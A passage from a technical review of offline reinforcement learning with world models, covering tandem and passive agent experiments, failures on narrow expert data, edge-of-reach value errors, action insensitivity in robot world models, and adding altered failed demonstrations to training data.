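The Tandem agent is the more revealing control because it trains on the same data as the Active agent, in the same order. Tandem agents still generally did worse, and the size, quality and order of the data can't be the reason. The two agents start from different random weights, so they develop different policies, and only the Active agent trains on data that shows its own policy's mistakes.

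Chen and colleagues blended the Active agent's starting weights with other random weights and trained Tandem agents from the blends. Even a small deviation from the Active agent's starting weights eventually led to a large difference in performance, although they ran this test with only one seed. For Passive agents, copying the Active agent's starting weights made no significant difference.

### The tandem experiment before world models

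The design comes from research on agents without a world model. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based it on a 1963 psychology experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

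Ostrovski and his co-authors trained two copies of Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return of each possible action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. One copy played Atari games, and both trained on the resulting data in identical batches. The copy that did not play, which they called "passive", corresponds to Chen and colleagues' Tandem agent. Over 57 games, the passive copy generally failed to learn adequately from data that was good enough for the copy that played. After 100 million steps, the two copies preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of the states in the data, on average.

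The two networks tended to estimate similar values for the actions that the active agent usually took. Their estimates differed more for the other actions, which the data rarely contained. A slight overestimate of the value of one of those actions is enough to make the passive agent choose it, and the agent never gets data on the consequences.

Several variations support this explanation:

- More random actions by the active agent improved the passive agent's relative score. Randomness in the game itself, which sometimes repeated the previous action, did not help, because it doesn't add new choices to the data.
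- A larger replay buffer delayed the passive agent's decline but mostly did not prevent it.
- Extra training updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply undertrained.
- If the two agents shared all layers of the network except the last, and only the last layer learned passively, the passive agent did as well as the active one. This suggests that the way a deep network generalizes to rare actions is part of the problem.

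In the variation closest to expert data, the "forked" tandem, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for part of its budget, froze its policy, and had an identical copy continue training on a stream of new data from that policy. Although the copy started with the same good policy that generated its data, its score fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. The score fell more slowly when the copy trained instead on a frozen replay buffer, a fixed set of data from many successive policies.

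The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 per cent of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it closed at 50 per cent. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) later repeated the design with a passive agent that generated 10 per cent of the shared data. That agent still scored significantly below its partner.

### How the ball gets lost in the maze

Chen and colleagues' point-mass maze shows how the failure unfolds in a world-model agent. The task-trained Active agent steers the ball to the goal along a few routes. The researchers counted how often the training data had visited the places along each trained agent's final route. The median was 650 for the Active agent, 54.5 for the Passive agent and 37 for the Tandem agent.

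Part of this gap is unavoidable because the Active agent's own runs filled the buffer. The offline agents' final routes also did appear in the buffer, though rarely. Still, the buffer contained hundreds of examples of a route that worked, and the offline agents left that route for places about 12 to 18 times less familiar.

Chen and colleagues propose the following chain of events:

1. During training, the actor tries imagined moves away from the well-recorded routes. The model predicts some of these moves wrongly, and the critic overrates them. The offline agent never tries them in the real maze, so it keeps its mistaken estimate.
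2. In the real maze, the ball turns away from the usual route while the world-model loss is still low. The model still recognizes the surroundings at this point, so the first mistake comes from the policy.
3. The ball enters a rarely recorded area. The encoder and the model's memory now produce a latent state (the compressed description that the policy receives) that does not match the ball's real position.
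4. The policy chooses its next action from this wrong description. The action can take the ball further from familiar places, which makes the next description worse.

The cycle continues until the episode ends or the ball happens to return to a familiar area, but the policy is unreliable there too. In the recorded episode, the ball oscillated for long periods.

An image from the model's decoder illustrates the third step. At step 84 of a 500-step episode, the decoded image showed a faint ball near the goal, while the real ball was still far from it in an unfamiliar part of the maze. A policy that receives this estimate will act as if the ball had almost reached the goal. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) describes a similar error, in which a robot video model trained on near-expert data ignored the commanded action and predicted a state closer to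 success.

The false description can also keep a warning system from detecting the problem. Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to detect unfamiliar policy inputs. For the Tandem agent in the maze, this detector sometimes registered little unfamiliarity even though the world-model loss was high, possibly because the model had encoded an unfamiliar image as a familiar latent state.

This step-by-step evidence comes from single test episodes in two tasks. In the second task, the simulated cheetah turned over and the world-model loss rose, but it was harder to see whether the policy had already gone wrong, because a slight change of gait is less obvious than a ball going the wrong way.

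### Are the overestimated values a cause or a symptom?

If the policy has learned to pursue rewards that the world model predicts but the environment does not give, the critic should overestimate the agent's return. Chen and colleagues tested this in seven tasks by comparing the critic's estimate with the discounted reward the agent then collected. The critics of both offline agents consistently overestimated returns, and their errors stayed much larger than those of the Active agent's critic throughout training.

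The measurement is rough because each true value came from one sampled run. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and places it elsewhere, even the Active agent's error was larger than the true value. The overestimates are also only loosely linked to performance. When the Passive agent controlled a running four-legged robot using camera images, its overestimates seemed to have little effect.

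Ostrovski and colleagues' earlier work with Double DQN is a further reason for caution, because it shows that inflated value estimates and poor performance can have separate causes. Double DQN learns by bootstrapping, updating one estimate towards a target that includes another of its own estimates, so errors can compound. When the passive agent used the active agent's targets instead of its own, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but most of the performance gap remained. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the problem but was not its main cause. DreamerV3 learns differently, so this result may not carry over.

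### Sharing the world model does not close the gap

The offline agents have both a worse model and a worse policy, and Chen and colleagues tried to separate their effects. They gave one Tandem agent a copy of the Active agent's world model at every training step. It kept its own actor and critic, and its failures still never entered the data.

The result depended on the task. With direct measurements as input, the agent that controls a one-legged hopper performed almost as well as the Active agent, while the one that controls a four-legged robot still performed much worse. Sharing the model generally helped Tandem agents somewhat, which suggests that errors in their own models had been part of the problem.

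A second experiment gave a Passive agent a frozen copy of the Active agent's final world model. This agent still degraded, and unlike the Tandem agent, it did not clearly benefit from the better model. Chen and colleagues suggest that the policy gradually learns to exploit the frozen model's remaining errors. The Active agent's model keeps changing with new experience, so a policy has less opportunity to exploit its errors.

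But the policy could fail even if the model had no errors. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model in an offline agent with the true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. In many cases, the agent's performance collapsed.

Their explanation concerns short rollouts. If every rollout starts from a recorded state and lasts ten steps, the agent may be able to reach some states only at the last step. Training uses the estimated value of such a state to judge the action that led to it, but never updates that estimate, because no rollout continues from there. If the estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for the state, and the error spreads backwards to other states.

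Sims and colleagues tested this in a simple two-dimensional world by supplying the correct values for these edge-of-reach states alone. This fixed the failure, although it changed the values of only 0.4 per cent of the states visited in training. On a simulated walker, errors in predicted reward could not explain how large the estimated values grew. The predicted rewards would have had to be around 100 million, but they stayed below 10.

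The next table compares MOBILE, a leading method that penalizes uncertain predictions, with RAVL, Sims and colleagues' method, which trains several value estimators and uses the lowest estimate. "Medium-expert" data combines recordings of a mediocre policy and an expert, and "mixed" data is the experience an agent collected early in its training.

| Task and data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
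|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |

MOBILE penalizes model uncertainty, so its penalty is zero when it uses the true dynamics. Its collapse in that setting suggests that the penalty had been keeping the policy away from edge-of-reach states. Mixed data made the collapse less severe for the hopper but not for the walker.

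DreamerV3 may have the same weakness, since its imagined rollouts also start from recorded states and stop after 16 steps, although its critic differs from the value estimators that Sims and colleagues studied. If so, narrow data would hurt it in two ways, by making the model less accurate and by limiting where imagined rollouts can start. An online agent keeps adding the states its policy visits as new starting points. Chen and colleagues' experiments do not show how much each effect contributes.

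### Early, late and mixed experience

To test expert data, Chen and colleagues split the Active agent's million-step buffer at 500,000 steps and trained Passive agents on three datasets of equal size:

- The early half contains the agent's first attempts, which Chen and colleagues call suboptimal data.
- The late half contains mostly high-reward runs, which they call expert data.
- The mixed half is a uniform sample from the whole buffer.

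Agents trained on only the late half of the buffer lost even more performance than ordinary Passive agents, which train on all of it. Their world-model loss on test runs was significantly larger than the other agents', and it tended to grow during training. Mixing in early experience helped, but early experience alone was generally worse than the mixture, so the successful late runs were useful too.

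Comparing the three halves with each other is fairer than comparing them with the ordinary Passive agent. With a half-size dataset, a model is more likely to overfit, or learn the particular examples too closely and become less accurate elsewhere. The three halves have the same number of steps, so size can't explain the differences between them. Quality and coverage still vary together, because the late half contains more skilled behavior but a narrower range of situations.

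The maze with camera images was an exception to the general order, and it helps separate the effect of data quality from that of coverage. During the second half of training, the agent with mixed data did worse than the one with early data. The Active agent had learned to solve this maze before the 500,000-step split, so the early half of its data contained successful runs as well as the earlier wandering. The late half mostly repeated the same routes. Mixing the halves replaced some of the varied experience with repetition, which slightly raised the world-model loss.

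In this task, adding more skilled behaviour while holding the dataset's size constant made the agent worse. We would expect this if coverage was the limiting factor, but this is only one task, and Chen and colleagues offer the loss of diversity as a possible explanation.

### Was the late half really expert data?

The late half of a learning agent's experience is probably broader than human demonstrations or recordings of a fully trained expert, because the agent's policy is still changing and it is still trying different actions. On hard tasks, the agent may still be far from expert performance after 500,000 steps. The experiment may therefore understate the harm that narrow demonstrations cause.

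Lu and colleagues' expert data provide a useful check because they came from a policy that had finished learning. On the walking task, the returns of these expert episodes had a standard deviation of 12.4 on a scale of 1,000. The standard deviation was 81.6 in the other group's expert dataset, on which offline DreamerV2 had done much better. That group also made a "medium-expert" dataset from the second half of a replay buffer, after the agent had reached medium performance, which resembles Chen and colleagues' late half. Offline DreamerV2 averaged 72.3 out of 100 on this dataset, far above its score on Lu and colleagues' expert data.

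Training on true expert data failed for the simulated cheetah as well as the walker. Lu and colleagues' offline DreamerV2 agent scored 10.9 on the cheetah task with expert data and 61.6 with mixed data. The mixed set had twice as many transitions, but using five times as much expert data raised the expert score only to 11.3. A third task, a walking humanoid, doesn't help compare the datasets because the world-model agent scored almost zero with all of them.

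These results support the same conclusion as Chen and colleagues' study, using a stricter kind of expert data. They are not a replication, because they came earlier and used an older version of Dreamer. Given both studies, an unmodified Dreamer-type agent will probably do badly if it is trained only on narrow expert recordings.

### How much of the failure comes from DreamerV3 itself?

DreamerV3 was designed for online learning and has no pessimism, so nothing in its training discourages the policy from relying on predictions that the data barely supports. Chen and colleagues also kept its default training settings, some of which may be poorly suited to offline use.

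Lu and colleagues found that their offline version of DreamerV2 scored about 16 per cent lower on average with imagined rollouts of 15 steps, the usual online setting, than with 5. They attribute the drop to errors in longer rollouts, which offline training has no fresh data to correct. On expert data, the agent still did poorly with shorter rollouts. For the walker, it scored 4.8 with 5 steps and 3.1 with 15.

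Lu and colleagues' agent also used a form of pessimism, but it still failed. It trained seven dynamics predictors and reduced the reward wherever their predictions disagreed. On randomly generated states, the average penalty was 0.262 for predictors trained on expert data and 0.341 for those trained on medium data. The penalty should have been higher for the expert-trained predictors, because the expert recordings were less like those states. It therefore did little to identify states where the model was unreliable.

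A similar penalty did help with a four-legged robot in *Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025), which trained a world model on recordings of an expert policy for walking at a requested velocity. With a small penalty, a policy trained in that model earned high rewards there, but outside it the robot often collided with things or failed to walk. A moderate penalty produced a policy that worked, while a large one made the policy too conservative to learn well.

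Expert data can therefore work for some world-model agents. The results may differ because following many velocity commands produces more varied recordings than walking at one target speed. The two models also estimate uncertainty differently, and neither study isolates the cause.

Overfitting is another weakness that more careful training might reduce. In two robot-arm tasks with direct measurements as input, the Passive agent's performance declined during the second half of training while its world-model loss rose. Chen and colleagues attribute this to repeated training on a fixed dataset, and they saw similar behaviour in other tasks that used direct measurements. Stopping earlier might have preserved some performance, but it is hard to choose when to stop offline training without testing the policy in the real environment.

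### What kind of robustness did the study measure?

The tests began from each environment's usual starting states, and nobody pushed the robot or moved the ball. The study therefore measures whether an agent can stay on course, but not how well it would recover from an outside disturbance.

*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) tested agents without world models on simulated legged robots, altering their actions either at random or adversarially, to do as much harm as possible. Agents trained on medium-expert data matched those trained on expert data under normal conditions and random disturbances, and did better under adversarial ones. Agents trained on medium data alone often did best under adversarial disturbances, though in one environment they scored only about half as much as expert-trained agents under normal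 conditions. The paper attributes the added robustness to the data's broader coverage of states and actions.

An agent trained on expert data can therefore perform best in an ordinary test and still be vulnerable to disturbances. This is only indirect evidence about world-model agents, because a learned model may respond differently.

Chen and colleagues also use the world-model loss on test runs as a sign that the agent has reached unfamiliar states. This can raise false alarms, because the loss rises when part of the environment is random or hidden, even if the agent doesn't need to predict that part to do well. An agent may also choose the right action by luck in a state that its model predicts poorly.

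The loss can also stay low when an agent fails, as it did for the Passive agent in Freeway, a simplified Atari game about crossing a road. A collision sends the player straight back to a familiar starting position, so the agent spends little time in unfamiliar states. The scores are therefore stronger evidence of failure than the loss.

Offline training did not always hurt performance. Passive agents learned faster than the Active agent on some tasks, including four-legged running from camera images and pick-and-place, because they had good examples from the start. In a simplified version of Space Invaders, they solved the game without collecting any data of their own. In later experiments, Chen and colleagues found that adding exploratory data or a little fresh interaction often fixed the failures on other tasks.

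### The same recordings can be enough for an imitator

Recordings can contain the information needed to perform a task even when offline reinforcement learning does poorly on them. In Lu and colleagues' walker and cheetah tasks, behavioural cloning did better than the world-model agent on expert data and worse on mixed data. For the cheetah, behavioural cloning scored 67.4 on expert data and 25.0 on mixed data.

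An experiment with language models shows a similar contrast. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved all the answers a model wrote while it learned to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, in the same order and with the same learning rule. The copy's accuracy improved at first but fell almost to zero by step 100.

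Training another copy to imitate the saved answers worked much better. This copy received no rewards and no information about which answers were correct, yet it followed the original learning curve closely. Across four tests, the average gap was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. In several cases, a copy trained repeatedly to imitate just the last of 1,000 batches nearly matched the final model.

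Sheng and colleagues trace the collapse to one term in the learning rule, which compares each answer's reward with the average. This term has no overall effect when a model learns from its own answers. Once the copy differs slightly from the model that wrote the answers, the term pushes the two further apart, while imitation pulls them back together. A flawed world model causes failure through a different mechanism, but in both cases the learner drifted from the policy that produced its data and had no data of its own to correct the drift.

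Imitation can also give a world-model agent a better starting point. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game. Its actor trained entirely on rollouts simulated by the world model, and Dreamer 4 outperformed agents that relied only on behavioural cloning.

This result shows that offline world-model agents do not always fail, but Dreamer 4 differs from the agents in Chen and colleagues' study in several ways. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey that its author has since updated, the world model learned from 2,500 hours of varied human play, and the policy began as a copy of human behaviour before it improved in imagination. Dreamer 4 also has about 2 billion parameters, compared with 18 million in Chen and colleagues' agents. Its success could come from the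 broader data, the better starting policy, the larger model or a combination of these.

### Failures in robot training data

Several later robotics projects add failed attempts to the successful demonstrations in their training data. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) argues that training data usually relies on successful runs and so lacks the diversity world models need to simulate different kinds of failure. Its training set has 35,000 videos, each paired with an action sequence, and includes both successes and failures from 23 tasks. For each new task, the project adds about 50 successes and 50 failures.

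*WorldGuide* (2026) collects examples of two kinds of failure. Noisy controls, random object positions and scripted errors produce obvious mistakes, such as knocking an object over. Partly trained policies produce subtler ones, such as letting go slightly too early. These examples are meant to stop the model from predicting success when an attempt fails, an error similar to the decoder placing the ball near the goal.

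*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) offers some evidence that exploratory data is not always necessary. Its video world model, Prophet, was fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations from one robot dataset, but could still generate realistic-looking failures, such as stopping short of an object or drifting away after touching it. This ability may come from the other data the model was trained on before fine-tuning. The failures' plausible appearance also doesn't establish that the robot's actions would have caused them.

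## Does a model trained on expert behaviour learn what other actions would do?

A world model trained on expert behaviour can predict the next state accurately without learning how that state depends on the action. This is a problem for planning, which compares actions that the expert may never have taken in the same situation. If the model predicts much the same future for all of them, the planner has little basis for choosing. This tendency is called action insensitivity. Tests of robot world models have found partial forms of it, mostly when the robot handles objects. Few of these tests compare narrow with broad training data, so they are better evidence of how common the failure is than of what causes it.

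### Two rules that fit the same recordings

An invented corridor shows how the problem arises. It has 11 squares in a row, the goal is square 6, and the agent can move one square left or right. The expert always heads for the goal, so it moves right from squares 1 to 5 and left from squares 7 to 11. Two very different rules predict every recorded move correctly:

- Moving right adds 1 to the position, and moving left subtracts 1.
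- The agent ends up one square closer to square 6, whichever way it moves.

The two rules make different predictions about moves the expert never makes. Moving left from square 5 leads to square 4 under the true rule and to square 6 under the false one. If the agent has to travel from square 5 to square 2, the false rule is useless for planning because it predicts the same outcome for every plan. More recordings of the same expert would not help, because both rules would predict those perfectly too. A single recorded move from square 5 to square 4 would contradict the false rule, although a flexible model might learn it as an exception for that square only.

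Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, describe the general case. Let T be the true dynamics and π the behaviour policy. In the recordings, the next state follows the average

T^π(s′ | s) = ∫ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s) da,

which weights each action by how often the behaviour policy takes it. A learned model T̂ can collapse into an approximation of this average:

T̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ T^π(s′ | s).

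The right-hand side does not contain the action. If the environment has no randomness and the expert takes a fixed action π_E(s) in each state, the collapsed model is

T̂(s, a) = T(s, π_E(s)),

and its error on the expert's recordings is exactly zero. The false rule for the corridor is a model of this kind. So is the linear model that fits a controller's recordings while giving the action no effect, which persistent excitation would rule out.

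When the expert occasionally departs from its usual action, a model can reduce its training loss by using the action to predict the next state. Suppose the expert sometimes mistakenly moves left from square 5 instead of right. A model that ignores the action can do no better than predict squares 6 and 4 in proportion to how often they occur. Its average log loss is then 0.08 bits per prediction if the expert errs 1 per cent of the time, 0.47 bits at 10 per cent and 1 bit at 50 per cent, compared with zero for a model that has learned the true rule. With a nearly perfect expert, learning what the action does therefore reduces the loss only slightly, and larger errors elsewhere could easily outweigh that reduction.

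In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for models that predict whether an attempt will succeed. If the situation determines each recorded action, every predictor that uses the action has a counterpart that ignores it and fits the data equally well. But if the data contains matched pairs, in which one action succeeds and a different action fails from the same situation, a predictor that ignores the action has an average loss of at least one bit per example on those pairs.

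Both arguments are about which rules the data permits. A trained network may still find the true rule, because it applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones. In the corridor, "left subtracts 1" is at least as simple as the alternative, and the expert demonstrates it on five squares. Only experiments can show which kind of rule a network tends to learn.

### Familiar states and actions in new combinations

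Nam and colleagues built a benchmark, also called AnyGoal, to test this. They took four simulated tasks that researchers often use for world models and gave them eight new goals.

| Base task | Variant without object contact | Variants with object contact |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom: move between two rooms through a narrow gap | Route: follow a triangular path | None |
| Push-T: push a T-shaped block onto a target | Avoid-T: reach a corner without touching the block | Stack-T: lay the block across the target; Anti-goal: push the block away from the target |
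| Insert-Peg: put a peg into a slot with a robot arm | Avoid-Peg: move the arm around the box without touching the peg | Extract-Peg: pull the peg out and put it elsewhere |
| Cube: pick up a cube and put it down | Cube-Hop: move and turn the gripper without moving the cube | Cube-Diagonal: grip the cube by opposite edges |

The variants keep the base task's physics. For each one, the researchers checked that at least 95 per cent of its positions, joint angles and actions were typical of the base task's data, taking one factor or a small group at a time. They separately estimated how often the full combination of state and action was typical. In the corridor, pairing each of the ten non-goal squares with each of the two directions gives 20 combinations. The expert covers ten of them, and an AnyGoal-style variant would concentrate on the other ten.

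The variants with object contact are harder than this comparison suggests. Moving left has the same effect from every square of the corridor, but gripping a cube by its edges is physically different from gripping it by its faces. The data can include every position and action involved but no examples of that kind of contact.

Nam and colleagues tested five models that work from images. Three, LeWorldModel, Sensorimotor World Model and DINO-WM, predict a compressed description of the future image. The other two, DriftWorld and IRASim, generate the image itself. The study also tested three smaller models that received the true state from the simulator, such as the exact position of the block. If the smaller models also fail, misread images can't fully explain the failures.

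The agent used MPC to plan with each model. The goal was the state reached 25 steps later in a recorded episode of the variant, and the agent had 50 steps to get there. It carried out each 25-step plan in full, so it could replan only once. The table gives success rates in per cent, with an average for the three true-state models.

| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
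|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TwoRoom** | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 |
| Route | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 |
| **Push-T** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 91 |
| Avoid-T | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Stack-T | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 64 |
| Anti-goal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 79 |
| **Insert-Peg** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 72 |
| Avoid-Peg | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 87 |
| Extract-Peg | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 20 |
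| **Cube** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 25 |
| Cube-Hop | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 77 |
| Cube-Diagonal | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 16 |

### Why contact is harder than open space

With the true state as input, the models did at least as well in every variant without object contact as in the base task, but worse in every variant with contact. The drop was largest for the peg, from 72 per cent when inserting it to 20 per cent when extracting it. Since the input gave the exact position of every object, the models must have predicted the effects of contact poorly or in a way that misled the planner.

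Their prediction errors also grew. On Stack-T, the error over five time steps was 70 to 476 times as large as on Push-T, depending on the model. These ratios are large partly because the errors on the base task were tiny. On Cube-Diagonal, two of the models had errors about 1,000 times their base error. The third model's error fell, but it had little accuracy to lose because its base error was already about 1,000 times as large as the others'.

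Success in open space does not prove that the models had learned the true dynamics there. Reaching a position is easier than moving an object to one, which probably explains why the true-state models scored 77 per cent on Cube-Hop and only 25 per cent on the base task. Two of the three had prediction errors 14 and 30 times as large on Cube-Hop, but still planned better. In open space, many action sequences lead to the goal, and the planner needs to find only one.

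Image-based models also failed in some of these easier cases. On Avoid-T, which only requires moving around a flat surface without touching the block, LeWorldModel's success rate fell from 85 to 27 per cent and DINO-WM's from 74 to 11. A new combination of familiar positions can produce an image unlike any in the training data, so the encoder may represent the scene wrongly before the model predicts anything. DINO-WM's fixed encoder had been trained on a large set of other images, but this was not enough to prevent the failure.

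That explanation does not fit the Route variant. In TwoRoom, images differ only in the agent's position, and the Route positions are familiar, so the images are too. Yet planning with LeWorldModel, DriftWorld and IRASim was worse on Route, while their prediction errors stayed about the same or fell. Nam and colleagues suggest that a model's compressed representation can distort the differences that matter for planning, even when its predictions are accurate on average.

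Sensorimotor World Model was the exception on Avoid-T, scoring 85 per cent in both the base task and the variant. It has nearly the same architecture as LeWorldModel but a different training objective, in which an additional network must infer the agent's action from the descriptions before and after it. This encourages the encoder to retain the effects of actions, and the result suggests that changing the objective can reduce the problem without broader data. However, the change did not solve the contact problem, as the model scored 32 per cent on Stack-T, below LeWorldModel's 46.

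### Measuring sensitivity to the action

Planning scores cannot show directly whether a model is ignoring the action. Nam and colleagues therefore kept the state fixed, replaced the recorded action *a* with other actions *a′* from a set A, and measured how much the model's internal prediction changed:

S(s) = (1/|A|) Σ ‖φ(s, a) − φ(s, a′)‖, summed over every a′ in A.

Here φ(s, a) is the model's internal representation of what follows action *a* in state *s*. A fully collapsed model would score zero. In TwoRoom, the set contained nine moves, one for each combination of −1, 0 and 1 in the two directions. Choosing actions was harder in the peg task because they are motor commands with no simple geometric meaning. The researchers chose nine commands that were close to those in the data and moved the hand to nine roughly evenly spaced points.

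The model was less sensitive to actions where the goal left the expert little choice. In Push-T, for example, an expert far from the block almost always moves towards it, and the model responded less to other moves there. The researchers found similar patterns where the TwoRoom expert heads for the gap, where the arm carries the peg to its slot, and where the gripper is low and mostly moves up or down.

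The drop was partial, and Nam and colleagues conclude only that the models may rely to some extent on the expert's habits. They also warn that low sensitivity does not always mean a wrong prediction. Near a wall, for instance, several moves may have the same result. Comparing each score with the simulator's response to the same actions would show which low scores reflect wrong predictions.

### What AnyGoal does not test

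All the models learned from recordings of the base tasks, with no exploratory data. AnyGoal shows that models trained on goal-directed behaviour often fail at new goals, but it can't show whether broader data would have prevented this. Testing that would require training the same models on an exploratory dataset of the same size.

A model trained on the variants themselves would be a useful second control. Nobody trained one, so we don't know how well these models could do on Extract-Peg, for example, with ideal data. Some of the drop from 72 to 20 per cent may reflect a harder task. The true-state models' scores on Cube are especially hard to interpret because they were low even on the task the models had trained on.

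Nam and colleagues do argue that a model should not need data on every combination. Suppose that each part of the next state depends on only a few features of the current state and action. A block's movement might depend on the gripper's position relative to the block and on the gripper's motion, but not on where the target is. If the model has learned each of these local rules correctly, and the new task uses only local inputs that the data covers, its total error is at most

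√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²),

where ε_k is the largest error of the rule for part *k* on the inputs that the data covers. The overall combination can be completely new.

This is a much weaker requirement than covering every state-action pair, but it assumes that the model has already learned the right rules. Expert data alone may not be enough to learn them, as in the corridor example. The model must also identify which rules apply, since a block moves differently when it is free, in contact or held by the gripper. Exploratory data could help with both by separating the effect of an action from the situation in which the expert usually takes it.

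### Robot models that predict success for failing actions

Xu and colleagues studied a practical consequence of weak action sensitivity. Their main model, Cosmos Policy, is a single network that chooses a robot's actions, predicts future images and estimates the value of the outcome, which should be high for actions that lead to success. They tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

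Their repair method, CureWM, creates the missing comparisons deliberately:

1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment in it, such as the grasp.
2. Leave the actions before that moment unchanged and alter the later ones, for example by weakening the grip, tilting the wrist or letting go too early. Repeat this at several levels of severity.
3. Run each altered sequence in the simulator or on the robot to find out whether it really fails.
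4. Add the failures and the surviving successes to the original training data, and train the model further with its usual objective.

The altered runs came from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal. They added 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 official records, which already included 300 failed attempts.

The researchers then tested the model on 484 failed and 1,196 successful sequences from other altered demonstrations. "Optimism" is the share of failed sequences that the model gives a value above 0.5, and a false alarm is a successful sequence that it gives a value of 0.5 or less. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen successful sequence gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failed one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

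The next table compares CureWM with a baseline trained for the same number of steps on the official data alone. Each cell gives the baseline first. The last column shows how often the robot completed its task.

| LIBERO group | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% | 96.4% → 94.8% |
| Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% | 95.6% → 96.2% |
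| Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% | 99.0% → 99.8% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% | 96.2% → 95.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the baseline could not distinguish these successes from failures at all. CureWM made it much better at this but also increased false alarms. CureWM also helped somewhat in the Spatial and Object groups, for which the training data contained no altered runs.

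The results on LIBERO-10, which consists of longer tasks, show why optimism alone is a poor measure. Only 2.5 per cent of failures received a high value, but fewer than 1 per cent of successes did. This may be because training discounts a future success by 1 per cent per step, so even a certain success is worth less than 0.5 if it is more than 68 steps away. However, AUROC, which does not depend on the 0.5 threshold, shows that the model still ranked successes and failures almost at random.

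The headline figure of 30.2 per cent also comes from the best of four training runs. The others gave 37.6, 40.9 and 43.0 per cent, still far below the baseline. Most of the demonstrations behind the test sequences appeared in the official training data, although their altered versions did not. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations entirely new to the model. Optimism on those 53 failures fell from 28.3 to 11.3 per cent, but they came from only three demonstrations.

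The improvement varied by type of error. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip and from 0.57 to 0.78 for an early release, but stayed close to 0.5 for shaking during contact. For a tilted wrist it rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but the false-alarm rate nearly doubled to 68.4 per cent. When Xu and colleagues left tilted-wrist examples out of the added data, the model's predictions for that error became slightly less optimistic in one test set and more optimistic in the other. The model had apparently learned about particular errors more than about actions in general, although it still improved somewhat on weak grips and early releases when examples of that error were left out.

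### Altered actions compared with ordinary failures

Xu and colleagues tested whether adding any failures would help, as it should if the problem were simply a shortage of them. They ran the released policy for 8,000 episodes, which produced 238 failures, and matched 140 of these, task by task, with 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Each group of 140 went into its own training set, along with the official data and the same 580 successful altered runs. Training lasted 7,500 steps on each set.

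| Added failures | Average value of failing actions | Average value of successful actions | Gap | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 | 79.3% |
| Ordinary policy failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 | 66.9% |
| Failures from altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 | 46.9% |

Ordinary failures lowered the model's estimates for all actions. Failures from altered demonstrations lowered its estimates for failing actions but left those for successful actions almost unchanged. The argument about matched pairs predicts this difference. An ordinary failure can differ from a success in its starting position, its timing and every action, so the model can learn to associate the outcome with any of these. An altered demonstration shares its beginning with a success, so the most obvious difference is in the later actions.

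But the test favoured the altered demonstrations, because the 484 test failures were made the same way, with the same types of error. A test on ordinary policy failures might have shown a smaller advantage or none. Xu and colleagues also note that the two sources differ in the type, timing and coverage of their failures, so the shared beginnings may not be the only cause of the advantage.

This comparison is relevant to other projects that collect failures, such as WorldGuide, which uses both noisy or scripted controls and partly trained policies. Controlled changes to an action may teach a model more per example about that action's effect, while a policy's own mistakes are closer to what the model will encounter in use. Neither project measures which combination works best.

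Successful runs in the data matter as well as the number of failures. When the researchers removed the 580 successful altered runs from CureWM's data, optimism was 43.4 to 49.0 per cent in two training runs, compared with 30.2 to 43.0 per cent for the full method. The successes probably help the model learn which changes are harmless.

### Better predictions did not bring better control

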